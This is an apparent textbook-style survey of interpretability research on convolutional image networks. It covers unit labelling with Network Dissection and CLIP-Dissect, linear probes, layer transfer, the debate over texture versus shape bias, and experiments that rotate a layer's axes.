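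| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All units with an accepted phrase | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Human phrases accepted in the further round | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
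| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colour units fall from 38% of the first layer to 5% of the fifth, while object units rise from 2% to 45%. The share of object units rises most between the second and third layers, from 9% to 28%. Textures account for between 17% and 21% of the units in each of the first four layers and 9% in the fifth, so they do not follow the simple order from early to late.

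Raters accepted far fewer of the automatic labels than of the human phrases, especially in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden having too few words for simple patterns. In the fifth layer, raters still accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for texture units, compared with 75% for object units. In some disagreements, the two labels describe the same pictures in different ways. For one unit in the fourth layer, people wrote "windows" and the automatic label was "chequered". For another, they wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk".

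These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, because they include only units that people had already managed to describe. This excludes 24% of the units in the fifth layer and 41% in the first. Network Dissection can still label such units if their IoU is high enough.

### How the network and its training change the counts

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of networks trained on objects or scenes. ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks mostly ranked higher, but they also tend to have more units in that layer, and the researchers acknowledge that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG had the highest score.

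When the fifth layer of AlexNet was enlarged from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts had a detector, though accuracy at classifying scenes changed by only about half a percentage point. Enlarging the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The wide version also lacked AlexNet's fully connected layers, so width alone may not explain the first increase in concepts.

The training task greatly affects which detectors a network learns. Networks trained on scenes have more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, which fits the earlier finding that scene networks learn to detect the objects a scene contains. A ResNet trained to write captions for photographs also had many object detectors. Zhou and colleagues found that self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels (for example, by putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order), had many texture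 detectors but few object detectors. The network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. One trained to predict the sound accompanying a video had some detectors for people and cars, which make sounds. These self-supervised tasks date from about 2015 to 2017, so the results may not apply to later methods.

Some other changes matter less. AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly switches units off, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization and rotating the axes, however, reduce the count considerably, as the later section on units and directions explains.

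A unit's label can also change as the network learns, or when it is later trained on new data. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Some units switched concepts during training, including one that first detected roads and ended up detecting airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their concept. Two units for dogs became units for horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. Most of the units that changed switched to a concept that resembled the old one, usually in shape or texture.

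### A lower count for object parts

Before Network Dissection, researchers had often claimed from a few images that units detect the parts of objects. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this claim in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used an AlexNet further trained to locate objects, and 105 labelled parts, such as a horse's ear or a bicycle's wheel, from 16 kinds of objects.

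The test favoured the network in several ways. It used images from the network's own training set and looked only inside the boxes around objects. For each unit and part, a regression shifted and resized the detected region to fit the part. A search algorithm then picked the combination of units that worked best together. A detection counted as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the box around the part. The cut-off in Network Dissection is a tenth of that, but the two are not directly comparable because Network Dissection calculates IoU over all pixels in a dataset rather than for a single box.

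Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most instances of a part and has few false alarms. Only 34 of the 105 parts met their 30% threshold in the fifth layer. The best single units had a mean score of 19.0%, or 6.1% without the regression, and the best combinations of units had 24.2%. But for 71 parts, the chosen units found more than half of all instances. Many parts fell below the threshold because the units also responded to many other things. Detection worked best for large parts, such as torsos, and for smaller parts that matter for recognition, such as wheels.

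In a second test, two experts looked at the ten images that activated a unit most, for each unit and kind of object, and checked whether at least seven showed the same thing in the highlighted area. On average across the kinds of object, 7% of the units in the fifth layer responded to a part, 3% to the background and 10% to something else, such as a colour or several parts together. In 78% of cases, the experts could not identify a concept.

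The 78% and the table above, where 76% of the units in the fifth layer have an accepted description, seem to conflict mainly because they count different things, though the networks were also trained differently. The table has one entry per unit, based on its top images from a whole dataset. The experts judged each unit once for every kind of object, so a perfect wheel detector would count as a failure on cats, cows and bottles. The 78% therefore shows that a label based on the very top images gives little information about what a unit does on most objects, not that most units are meaningless. For example, one unit responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats.

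The units that people can name also affect classification more than one would expect from their number. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues zeroed the feature map of one unit at a time and measured how much the score of the correct class fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 units made a clear difference to a given class, and 40% of these responded to an object part. The average score was 69.2 with all units intact. Removing all nine lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 lowered it by 28.8. But 18% of the important units had no identifiable concept, so a list of labelled units would omit some that the classification depends on.

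Training on scenes had the opposite effect to the one reported in Network Dissection. The best combinations of units averaged 18.1% in a scene network and 23.2% in one trained on ImageNet. The two results are compatible if classifying scenes requires detecting whole objects more than their parts. A count of "detectors" thus depends on the kind of concept as well as on the rule.

### Labels without labelled pixels

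A label can be too broad even if the overlap is good. For example, one method matched an InceptionV1 unit for left-pointing whiskers to cats. Whiskers are part of the cat, so every whisker pixel the unit marks adds to its overlap with "cat". If the vocabulary has no word for whiskers, "cat" may be the best label available.

Newer methods can use a much larger vocabulary. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), for example, uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to estimate how well any word fits any image. The images therefore need no labels, and the candidate labels can come from any list of words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words.

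The method first has CLIP compare every word with every image. It then averages the unit's feature map for each image and finds the 100 images with the highest averages. For each word, it computes

score = log p(word | top images) − λ log p(word)

The first term is high if the word fits the unit's top images. The second term subtracts how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, weighted by λ. Suppose "animal" fits a unit's top images with a probability of 0.6 and "zebra" with 0.5, but the averages for the layer are 0.3 and 0.01. With λ = 1, "animal" scores log(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.7 and "zebra" scores log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9. "Zebra" wins because "animal" would fit many other units almost as well.

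CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a 50-layer ResNet in 3 minutes and 50 seconds, while Network Dissection took more than 4 hours. Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels' accuracy on the output layer, where the correct label of each unit is the name of its class. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on scenes, they tested the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden. Using the same images and words, CLIP-Dissect got 58% right and Network Dissection 44%. In the 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect got 95% right when it could choose only among the 1,000 class names. Output units are a favourable test because training forces each one to match a named class, whereas hidden units need not match any word.

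To evaluate the labels of hidden units, three online raters per unit looked at its ten top images and scored the label from 1 to 5. The average was 3.57, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random. In both networks, ratings were highest for the first convolution and lowest for the third of the four blocks after it. Network Dissection had done worst in AlexNet's first layer, so the problem there may have been its vocabulary rather than the units.

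CLIP-Dissect makes errors similar to the whisker case. In the first layer of a 152-layer ResNet, it gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. It also missed that a third unit responds to white backgrounds. Because it averages each feature map into one number, it cannot identify which part of the image activated the unit. A larger vocabulary doesn't solve this, and a word like "zebra" can make an early layer seem more advanced than it is.

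The labels usually fitted images that Oikarinen and Weng sampled from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only slightly related. Colour labels fitted these images better than labels for complex concepts did. The fit worsens partly because a dataset contains few images of any one object, so even a perfect detector would run out of examples.

A better test of a label is whether it helps people predict what a unit will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation on new cases as

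P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

One could show people two photographs of cats, one with whiskers pointing left and one with whiskers pointing right, and ask which activates the whisker unit more. People given the label "cat" would have to guess, so its usefulness on such pairs would be zero, while those given "whiskers pointing left" could answer correctly. People would do well with either label if the photographs showed a cat and a car, so the test has to include images that distinguish the proposed label from similar ones.

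### Scoring units without giving them a name

Other researchers measure how easy a unit is to understand without assigning it a label. They build on the two-photograph test by Borowski and colleagues, showing people images that activate the unit strongly and weakly as a guide. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) provides a dataset of these results for units from nine models. Whether a unit responds at a single spot in the image, or to only a few images, did not predict people's success.

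Such experiments are expensive, so in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program. The program uses a model of how similar two images look to people to compare each of the two new photographs with the strongly and the weakly activating examples. It then converts the differences into a probability of choosing correctly. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 such choices, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

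These scores correlated with the human results for single units at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, and ran the experiment with 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the easy units, worse on random ones and worst on the hard ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the human data.

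Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that both the position and the width of a layer affect how interpretable its units are. They also found that models that classify better tend to have less interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, that networks whose features classify better have more unique object detectors. But they counted the different concepts detected in one layer, while the newer study averages over all units, and a wide layer can have many detectors but still have a low average. The earlier comparison also mixed supervised and self-supervised networks, which formed two separate clusters, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between them.

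A high score means that a unit's strongest images share something that sets them apart from its weakest ones. The score doesn't identify what they share, so the whisker unit could score well whether people call it "cat" or "whiskers". *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses separate automatic scores for how clear the theme of a unit's example images is and whether they have several themes, as in a polysemantic unit. It also scores how similar the concepts of different units are and how much they duplicate each other.

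### Information that unit counts miss

Counting labelled units can also underestimate what a layer contains. Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra (2021) tested whole layers in *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet*. They collected 100 images of clothing for each of ten colours and another 100 for each of ten patterns, such as stripes or polka dots. For every image, they averaged each feature map of a 50-layer ResNet to get one vector per layer. They classified each image by the five images with the most similar vectors. Guessing among ten colours or ten patterns would be right 10% of the time.

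| Output of | Colour | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| First residual block | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| Second residual block | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Third residual block | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| Fourth residual block | 78.4% | 92.5% |

The order agrees with the unit counts, since colour is classified best in an early layer and patterns in a later one, but the size of the change is very different. Only 5% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer had colour descriptions, but the last block of the ResNet still classified colour correctly for 78% of the images. A few colour units could be enough for that, or many units labelled as objects could each carry a little information about colour. The decline from 93.7% to 78.4% may not mean that colour information is lost. The method compares whole vectors, so accuracy also falls if other differences between the garments begin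 to outweigh colour.

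## Testing whether a layer encodes texture or shape

Unit labels can miss information that is spread over many units, which may be how the ResNet's last block retains colour. A layer can also encode something that has little effect on the network's answer, such as the text on the car in the earlier masking experiment.

Texture and shape are the best-studied example of both problems. A unit labelled "dog" may respond to a dog's outline or only to its fur, and Network Dissection cannot distinguish the two because Broden has no labels for shape. Texture means a pattern that looks much the same across a region, such as fur or elephant skin. Shape means the contours of an object, though some researchers count only its silhouette.

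### Training a linear probe on a frozen layer

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed a simple test of a whole layer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the layer's values as its input:

1. Run labelled images through the trained network and record the layer's values, h, for each image.
2. Train a classifier softmax(Wh + b) to predict the labels. W has one row of weights per class, b is a constant per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only W and b change, while the network stays frozen.
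3. Measure the classifier's error on new images.

Each row of W is a direction in the latent space, so the probe can combine information from many units.

Alain and Bengio trained probes at different depths of a 50-layer ResNet to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first residual block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at almost every block, although the training objective applies only to the network's final answer.

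The error falls because later layers put information about the image into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. They don't add information, since each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone and can only keep or lose what is there. For example, the edge filter described earlier gives 3 or −3 for an edge, depending on which side is bright, and 0 for even grey. A linear probe on this number cannot detect both kinds of edge, because no single threshold separates 3 and −3 from 0. If a layer has both the filter and its opposite, each followed by a ReLU, the probe can add their outputs. The sum is 3 for either kind of edge and 0 for even grey, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

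Probes can become more accurate from layer to layer even when a network's weights are random. When Alain and Bengio tested probes on images of handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% over the layers of an untrained network, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of what a layer has learned only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on the same layer of an untrained copy.

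Large layers are also difficult to probe. The first residual block outputs 28×28×256 values, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights and could memorize its training images. Alain and Bengio averaged each feature map into one number, which leaves 256 values. This is reasonable for texture, but it discards the positions that shape depends on. Such a probe can detect a shape only if some units already respond to the whole shape or to distinctive parts of it.

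### Reusing layers for another task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how much each layer depends on the task. They split the ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an AlexNet-like network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top, and trained the added layers on B. If the resulting network is as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the first n layers are general, at least with respect to B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B.

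The control was essential because accuracy on B fell even when the first four or five layers were frozen copies from network B, which had been trained on the same task. Yosinski and colleagues explain this by co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training, and new upper layers cannot recover that fit if the lower ones are frozen. Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation in layers 3 to 5, and from specialization in layers 6 and 7, which are fully connected.

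The loss also depends on how different the tasks are. By the last transferred layer, the loss was 8% when A and B were random halves and 25% when A contained man-made things and B natural ones. Even features from the distant task worked better than random weights, which brought accuracy close to chance from the third layer on.

Many researchers have cited this study for the view that filters become specialized in later layers. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues dispute that view in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*. They mainly examine depthwise separable networks, which split a convolution into two steps. The depthwise step slides a separate filter over each feature map, and the pointwise step, a 1×1 convolution, then mixes the maps. They repeated the experiment with man-made and natural classes on ConvNeXt Tiny, a recent depthwise separable network, but transferred only the depthwise filters.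 Accuracy was 86.9% with or without the transfer, and 86.2% when they shuffled the filters across layers.

A sequel, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), replaced all 49,632 depthwise filters in the largest ConvNeXt V2 with scaled and shifted copies of eight patterns. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random patterns instead, accuracy was 0.09%. The eight patterns resemble blurs, spots with a contrasting surround, and edge filters.

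These results are compatible with specialized units. A depthwise filter determines how neighbouring positions in a feature map combine, but not what the map represents. The same blur can smooth a map of wheels or a map of dog snouts. The pointwise weights largely determine what the maps represent, and the transfer test was inconclusive for these weights. On photographs of food, freezing them lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 63.6% even when they came from a network trained on the same photographs, so the loss may be due to co-adaptation.

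Their experiment with a 50-layer ResNet challenges the older view more strongly, because ordinary convolutions do both steps at once. With all 49 convolutional layers trained on man-made things and then frozen, the network kept 92.5% of its normal accuracy on natural ones. ResNets with 18 and 34 layers kept much less, about as much as the 2014 network. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialization were inherent in CNNs, deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it. But width may partly explain the result. The last block of the 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 units, four times as many as in the 18-layer one, so a new classifier has more features to use. A layer can contain units for particular man-made objects and still have enough other information to tell animals apart.

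### When shape and texture conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested what was then the usual account, that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into the shapes of whole objects. It used images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, made by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. A 50-layer ResNet classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 64%.

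The experiment had 16 categories, such as cat, car, clock and bottle. The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 images of textures to make 1,280 cue-conflict images. Four CNNs had classified all the original images correctly. People saw each cue-conflict image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on a category. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

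Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If 30 of 100 answers match the shape, 50 match the texture and 20 match neither, the shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for the ResNet and 17.2% for VGG-16. Both people and networks also gave many answers that matched neither category, which the score leaves out.

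The images that activate a unit most strongly are weak evidence that it encodes shape. In ordinary photographs, a dog's outline and fur occur together, so a unit in a late layer whose top images all show dogs may depend on either. For example, a unit in InceptionV1 that was thought to detect dog heads turned out to respond to fur.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the bias is not built into the architecture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Training a ResNet on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, instead of the original photographs raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. When tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it ranked the correct class among its top five answers 82.6% of the time (top-5 accuracy). A network trained on ordinary photographs had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on stylized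 ones.

### How far small patches go

ImageNet may not require a network to recognize whole shapes. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge measured how accurate a network can be using only small patches of an image. Their BagNets are 50-layer ResNets in which many of the 3×3 filters are replaced with 1×1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field. The receptive field in the last layer is therefore only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores. Because the average doesn't depend on how the patches are arranged, a picture of five separate wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a picture of a whole bicycle.

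BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary 50-layer ResNet. Some of the évidence they relied on was incidental to the object. For example, they often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera.

VGG-16 behaves like a BagNet in some respects, although a BagNet's ability to do this does not prove that ordinary networks work the same way. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that kept local patterns but destroyed the overall arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart also contributed almost independently to its scores. Such parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks resemble BagNets less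 than VGG-16 does.

Small patches can contain shapes as well as textures. Most of the evidence that BagNets used came from around the contours of objects or from features such as eyes, legs and a flamingo's beak, which are local shapes small enough to fit in a 33-pixel patch.

### Shape and texture in each layer

Cue-conflict images test only the network's final answer, and a layer may encode shape that later layers do not use. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They repainted photographs of single objects, each in five textures. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture. If a unit encodes texture, its values should be similar for the two images of a texture pair.

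For each unit, they calculated the correlation ρ between its values on the first images (zᵃ) and the second images (zᵇ) of all pairs of one type:

ρ = Cov(zᵃ, zᵇ) / √(Var(zᵃ) · Var(zᵇ))

MI(zᵃ, zᵇ) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a unit has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the first images of four texture pairs and 2, 1, 4 and 3 on the second images. The correlation is 0.6, so the MI is at least −½ ln(0.64), or about 0.22. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound would be 0.83.

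Islam and colleagues add up the correlations of all units in the layer, once for shape pairs and once for texture pairs. A softmax over these two scores and a baseline score, equal to the number of units, then divides the layer's dimensions between shape, texture and a remainder for everything else. They obtained these shares for AlexNet:

| | Shape, ImageNet | Shape, Stylized-ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Texture, Stylized-ImageNet |
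|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17.0% | 16.6% | 35.0% | 35.3% |
| pool1 | 19.0% | 18.8% | 31.7% | 31.8% |
| conv2 | 20.7% | 21.1% | 27.2% | 27.7% |
| pool2 | 20.7% | 21.1% | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| conv3 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| conv4 | 21.2% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| conv5 | 21.3% | 25.2% | 24.5% | 21.0% |
| pool3 | 21.7% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% |
| fc6 | 18.8% | 24.5% | 28.7% | 21.9% |
| fc7 | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 21.5% |

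With ordinary training, texture has the larger share in every layer. The gap narrows from 18 percentage points in conv1 to about 2 after the last pooling step, then widens to almost 13 in fc7. The network's texture bias may therefore come as much from the fully connected layers as from the convolutional ones. Training on stylized images hardly changes the first two convolutions, but it gives shape the larger share from conv3 on. In a 50-layer ResNet, this training mainly changes the last two of five stages.

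The percentages are better for comparing layers than for counting units. A conv1 unit has a receptive field of 11 pixels, so the 17% for shape can only reflect short pieces of contour that remain after the repainting. The bound on mutual information also assumes that a unit's values are normally distributed, which is doubtful after a ReLU has set many of them to zero. Network Dissection ranked the networks in nearly the same order for texture but counted fewer texture units, for example 499 instead of 692 of the 2,048 units in the ResNet's last stage.

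Islam and colleagues also trained a probe that preserves positions, a single 3×3 convolution on a frozen layer, to mark the object's silhouette or predict the class of each pixel. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet, the mean IoU for silhouettes rose from 44.7% in the first stage to 59.6% in the third and 70.6% in the fifth. For classes it was 4.6%, 10.9% and 50.9%, so the layers encode an object's location earlier than its class. The researchers call the amount of shape encoded in early stages surprising, but the last stage of an untrained ResNet scored 48.0% on silhouettes, more than the first stage of the trained one.

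### Removing one cue at a time

Later work has mostly attributed texture bias to training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann and colleagues, 2019) traced it to training objectives and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as blurring). Augmentation affected the bias more than the choice of architecture did. This summary comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025).

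Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict test. A "texture" taken from a chair or a clock also contains colours and pieces of contour. It covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue is more prominent and doesn't measure how well a network would do without that cue.

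They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting a photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles destroys the global shape, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up local shapes. Smoothing a photograph's surfaces with a filter that mostly keeps edges reduces texture, and converting it to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

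| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

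The ResNet with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy with less texture, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that modern training, with stronger augmentation and longer schedules, reduces this dependence. EfficientNet still depended heavily on local shape, so training is not the only factor.

The comparison between columns is less reliable than the comparison between rows, because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose less accuracy under smoothing simply because about half the texture remained. They acknowledge that their treatments reduce cues rather than eliminate them, and that shuffling creates artificial edges between tiles. In a further experiment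 that partly addresses the objection, they suppressed two cues at once. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

The results are also compatible with those from BagNets. The largest BagNet uses patches 33 pixels wide, and the tiles of a 6×6 grid on a 224-pixel image are about 37 pixels wide. More than 97% of the patches therefore cross a tile boundary, and shuffling the tiles disrupts them. Both studies suggest that features a few dozen pixels across matter more than the outline of the whole object. The disagreement is largely about whether to call such features texture or local shape.

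The results also depend on the kind of images. Removing colour generally hurt ResNets trained from scratch on medical images more than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Findings about ImageNet networks may therefore not hold for networks trained on skin lesions or farmland.

### Present, decodable or used

A layer contains information about a property if the layer's values depend on that property. The correlations of Islam and colleagues are evidence of such dependence. A successful probe also shows that a particular kind of classifier can decode the property. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. When the probe had three convolutions instead of one, the silhouette score for the same layer, the ResNet's last stage, rose from 70.6% to 79.8%. Transfer tests whether a layer is useful for another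 task, which requires that the new upper layers can extract what they need. It does not identify the property that makes the layer useful.

Cue-conflict and suppression experiments provide evidence about which cues the network as a whole uses. In a network with a single path, if changing an image's texture changes the answer, information about texture must pass through every layer on the way. These experiments do not show which units carry that information or whether a linear probe could decode it at a given depth.

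To show that a network uses what a layer encodes, researchers have to change the layer itself. Islam and colleagues came close to this when they zeroed the 300 units most specific to shape in the last stage of the ImageNet-trained ResNet. The score for naming the class of each pixel fell from 50.9% to 38.0%, but it also fell to 37.6% when they zeroed 300 texture units and to 40.0% when they zeroed 300 units specific to neither, so little of the drop was specific to shape. They also measured the output of their added convolution, not the ResNet's own classification. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured a network's own class scores when they zeroed single units. Doing the same with units or directions selected for shape would directly test whether classification depends on the shape information in a layer.

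## Deciding between single units and other directions

A linear probe can combine hundreds of units, while a unit label describes only one. A layer with 256 units has 256 axes but infinitely many other directions. Interpreting the units one by one makes sense only if their axes are more meaningful than random directions.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. In networks for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they collected the images with the highest values for one unit, then did the same for a random weighted combination of all units in the layer. The images for a random direction seemed to have as clear a theme as those for a unit. For example, the top images for one random direction in AlexNet showed white dogs.

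This evidence is weak because the researchers judged short rows of images by eye. Images with very high values in the same direction often have similar activation vectors, so they are likely to look alike whichever direction one picks. A row of top images also doesn't show how many other white dogs the direction misses.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection. Replacing all the axes with random ones should hardly change the number of unique detectors if most directions match some concept, but should reduce it if training aligns concepts with units.

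They took the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and multiplied the activation vector at every position by a random 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix Q. The rows of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so multiplying by Q rotates the latent space without changing any distance or angle. Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation. To generate Q, they filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and made its columns perpendicular one after another.

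The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes in place and α = 1 gives the full rotation. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets. The count dropped in both, but more in the one trained on scenes, which had more detectors before the rotation.

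The small weights in Q help to explain the loss. The squares of the 256 weights in each row add up to 1, so a typical weight has a magnitude of about 1/16. If an airplane unit has the value 16, it adds only about 1 or −1 to each new coordinate. The other 255 units, which respond to other things, also contribute to each coordinate, so no single coordinate tracks airplanes well.

The rotation doesn't remove any information. If g is the part of the network above the layer f, the original network computes g(f(x)). A network that receives r = Qf(x) and computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether training can find such a solution. They took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, froze it up to its last pooling step, and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one. A network can therefore classify just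 as well when hardly any of its units match a concept.

Their study also shows how Szegedy and colleagues could have missed the difference. For several concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit with the best coordinate of the rotated layer. The unit usually matched the concept better, both in its top images and in its IoU. For heads, however, the rotated coordinate's top images looked highly consistent, even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

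The test shows that units match concepts better than typical random directions do. It doesn't rule out other directions that match even better, because a random rotation is very unlikely to include the best direction for a given concept.

### Batch normalization and the count of detectors

The number of detectors also fell considerably when Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They conjecture that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This would have an effect similar to a random rotation.

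Zhou and colleagues use "whitens" loosely, since batch normalization leaves the units correlated. A rotation might still be easier when no unit has a much larger scale than the others. They did not test this explanation, for instance by measuring how far the axes turn during training with and without batch normalization. Networks that use batch normalization can also have many unique detectors. ResNet and DenseNet use it and had the most in the comparison of architectures, though their layers are also wider than AlexNet's.

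### Why a network's axes are not arbitrary

In a network without nonlinear steps, the axes would be arbitrary. The next layer could always multiply by the reverse rotation, so any set of axes would allow the same answers. ReLU changes this because it acts on each unit separately. Take a layer with two units and the rotation that turns (a, b) into (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b):

| Values before the ReLU | ReLU only | ReLU, then rotation | Rotation, then ReLU |
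|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −5) | (5, 0) | (3, −4) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Which values the ReLU removes depends on the axes, so it matters whether the rotation comes before or after it. If the rotation comes after the ReLU, the two inputs remain different and the next layer can undo the rotation. If it comes first, the ReLU sets every value to zero for both inputs, and no later layer can tell them apart.

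In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested the second case on a small CNN with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They rotated a layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze the layer and retrained all the later ones. Accuracy fell significantly, and it fell more for deeper layers. When they did this to one layer after another, the network performed about as badly as one whose early layers had random weights. Zhou and colleagues had applied their rotation after the ReLU and directly before a fully connected layer, so retraining could compensate for it.

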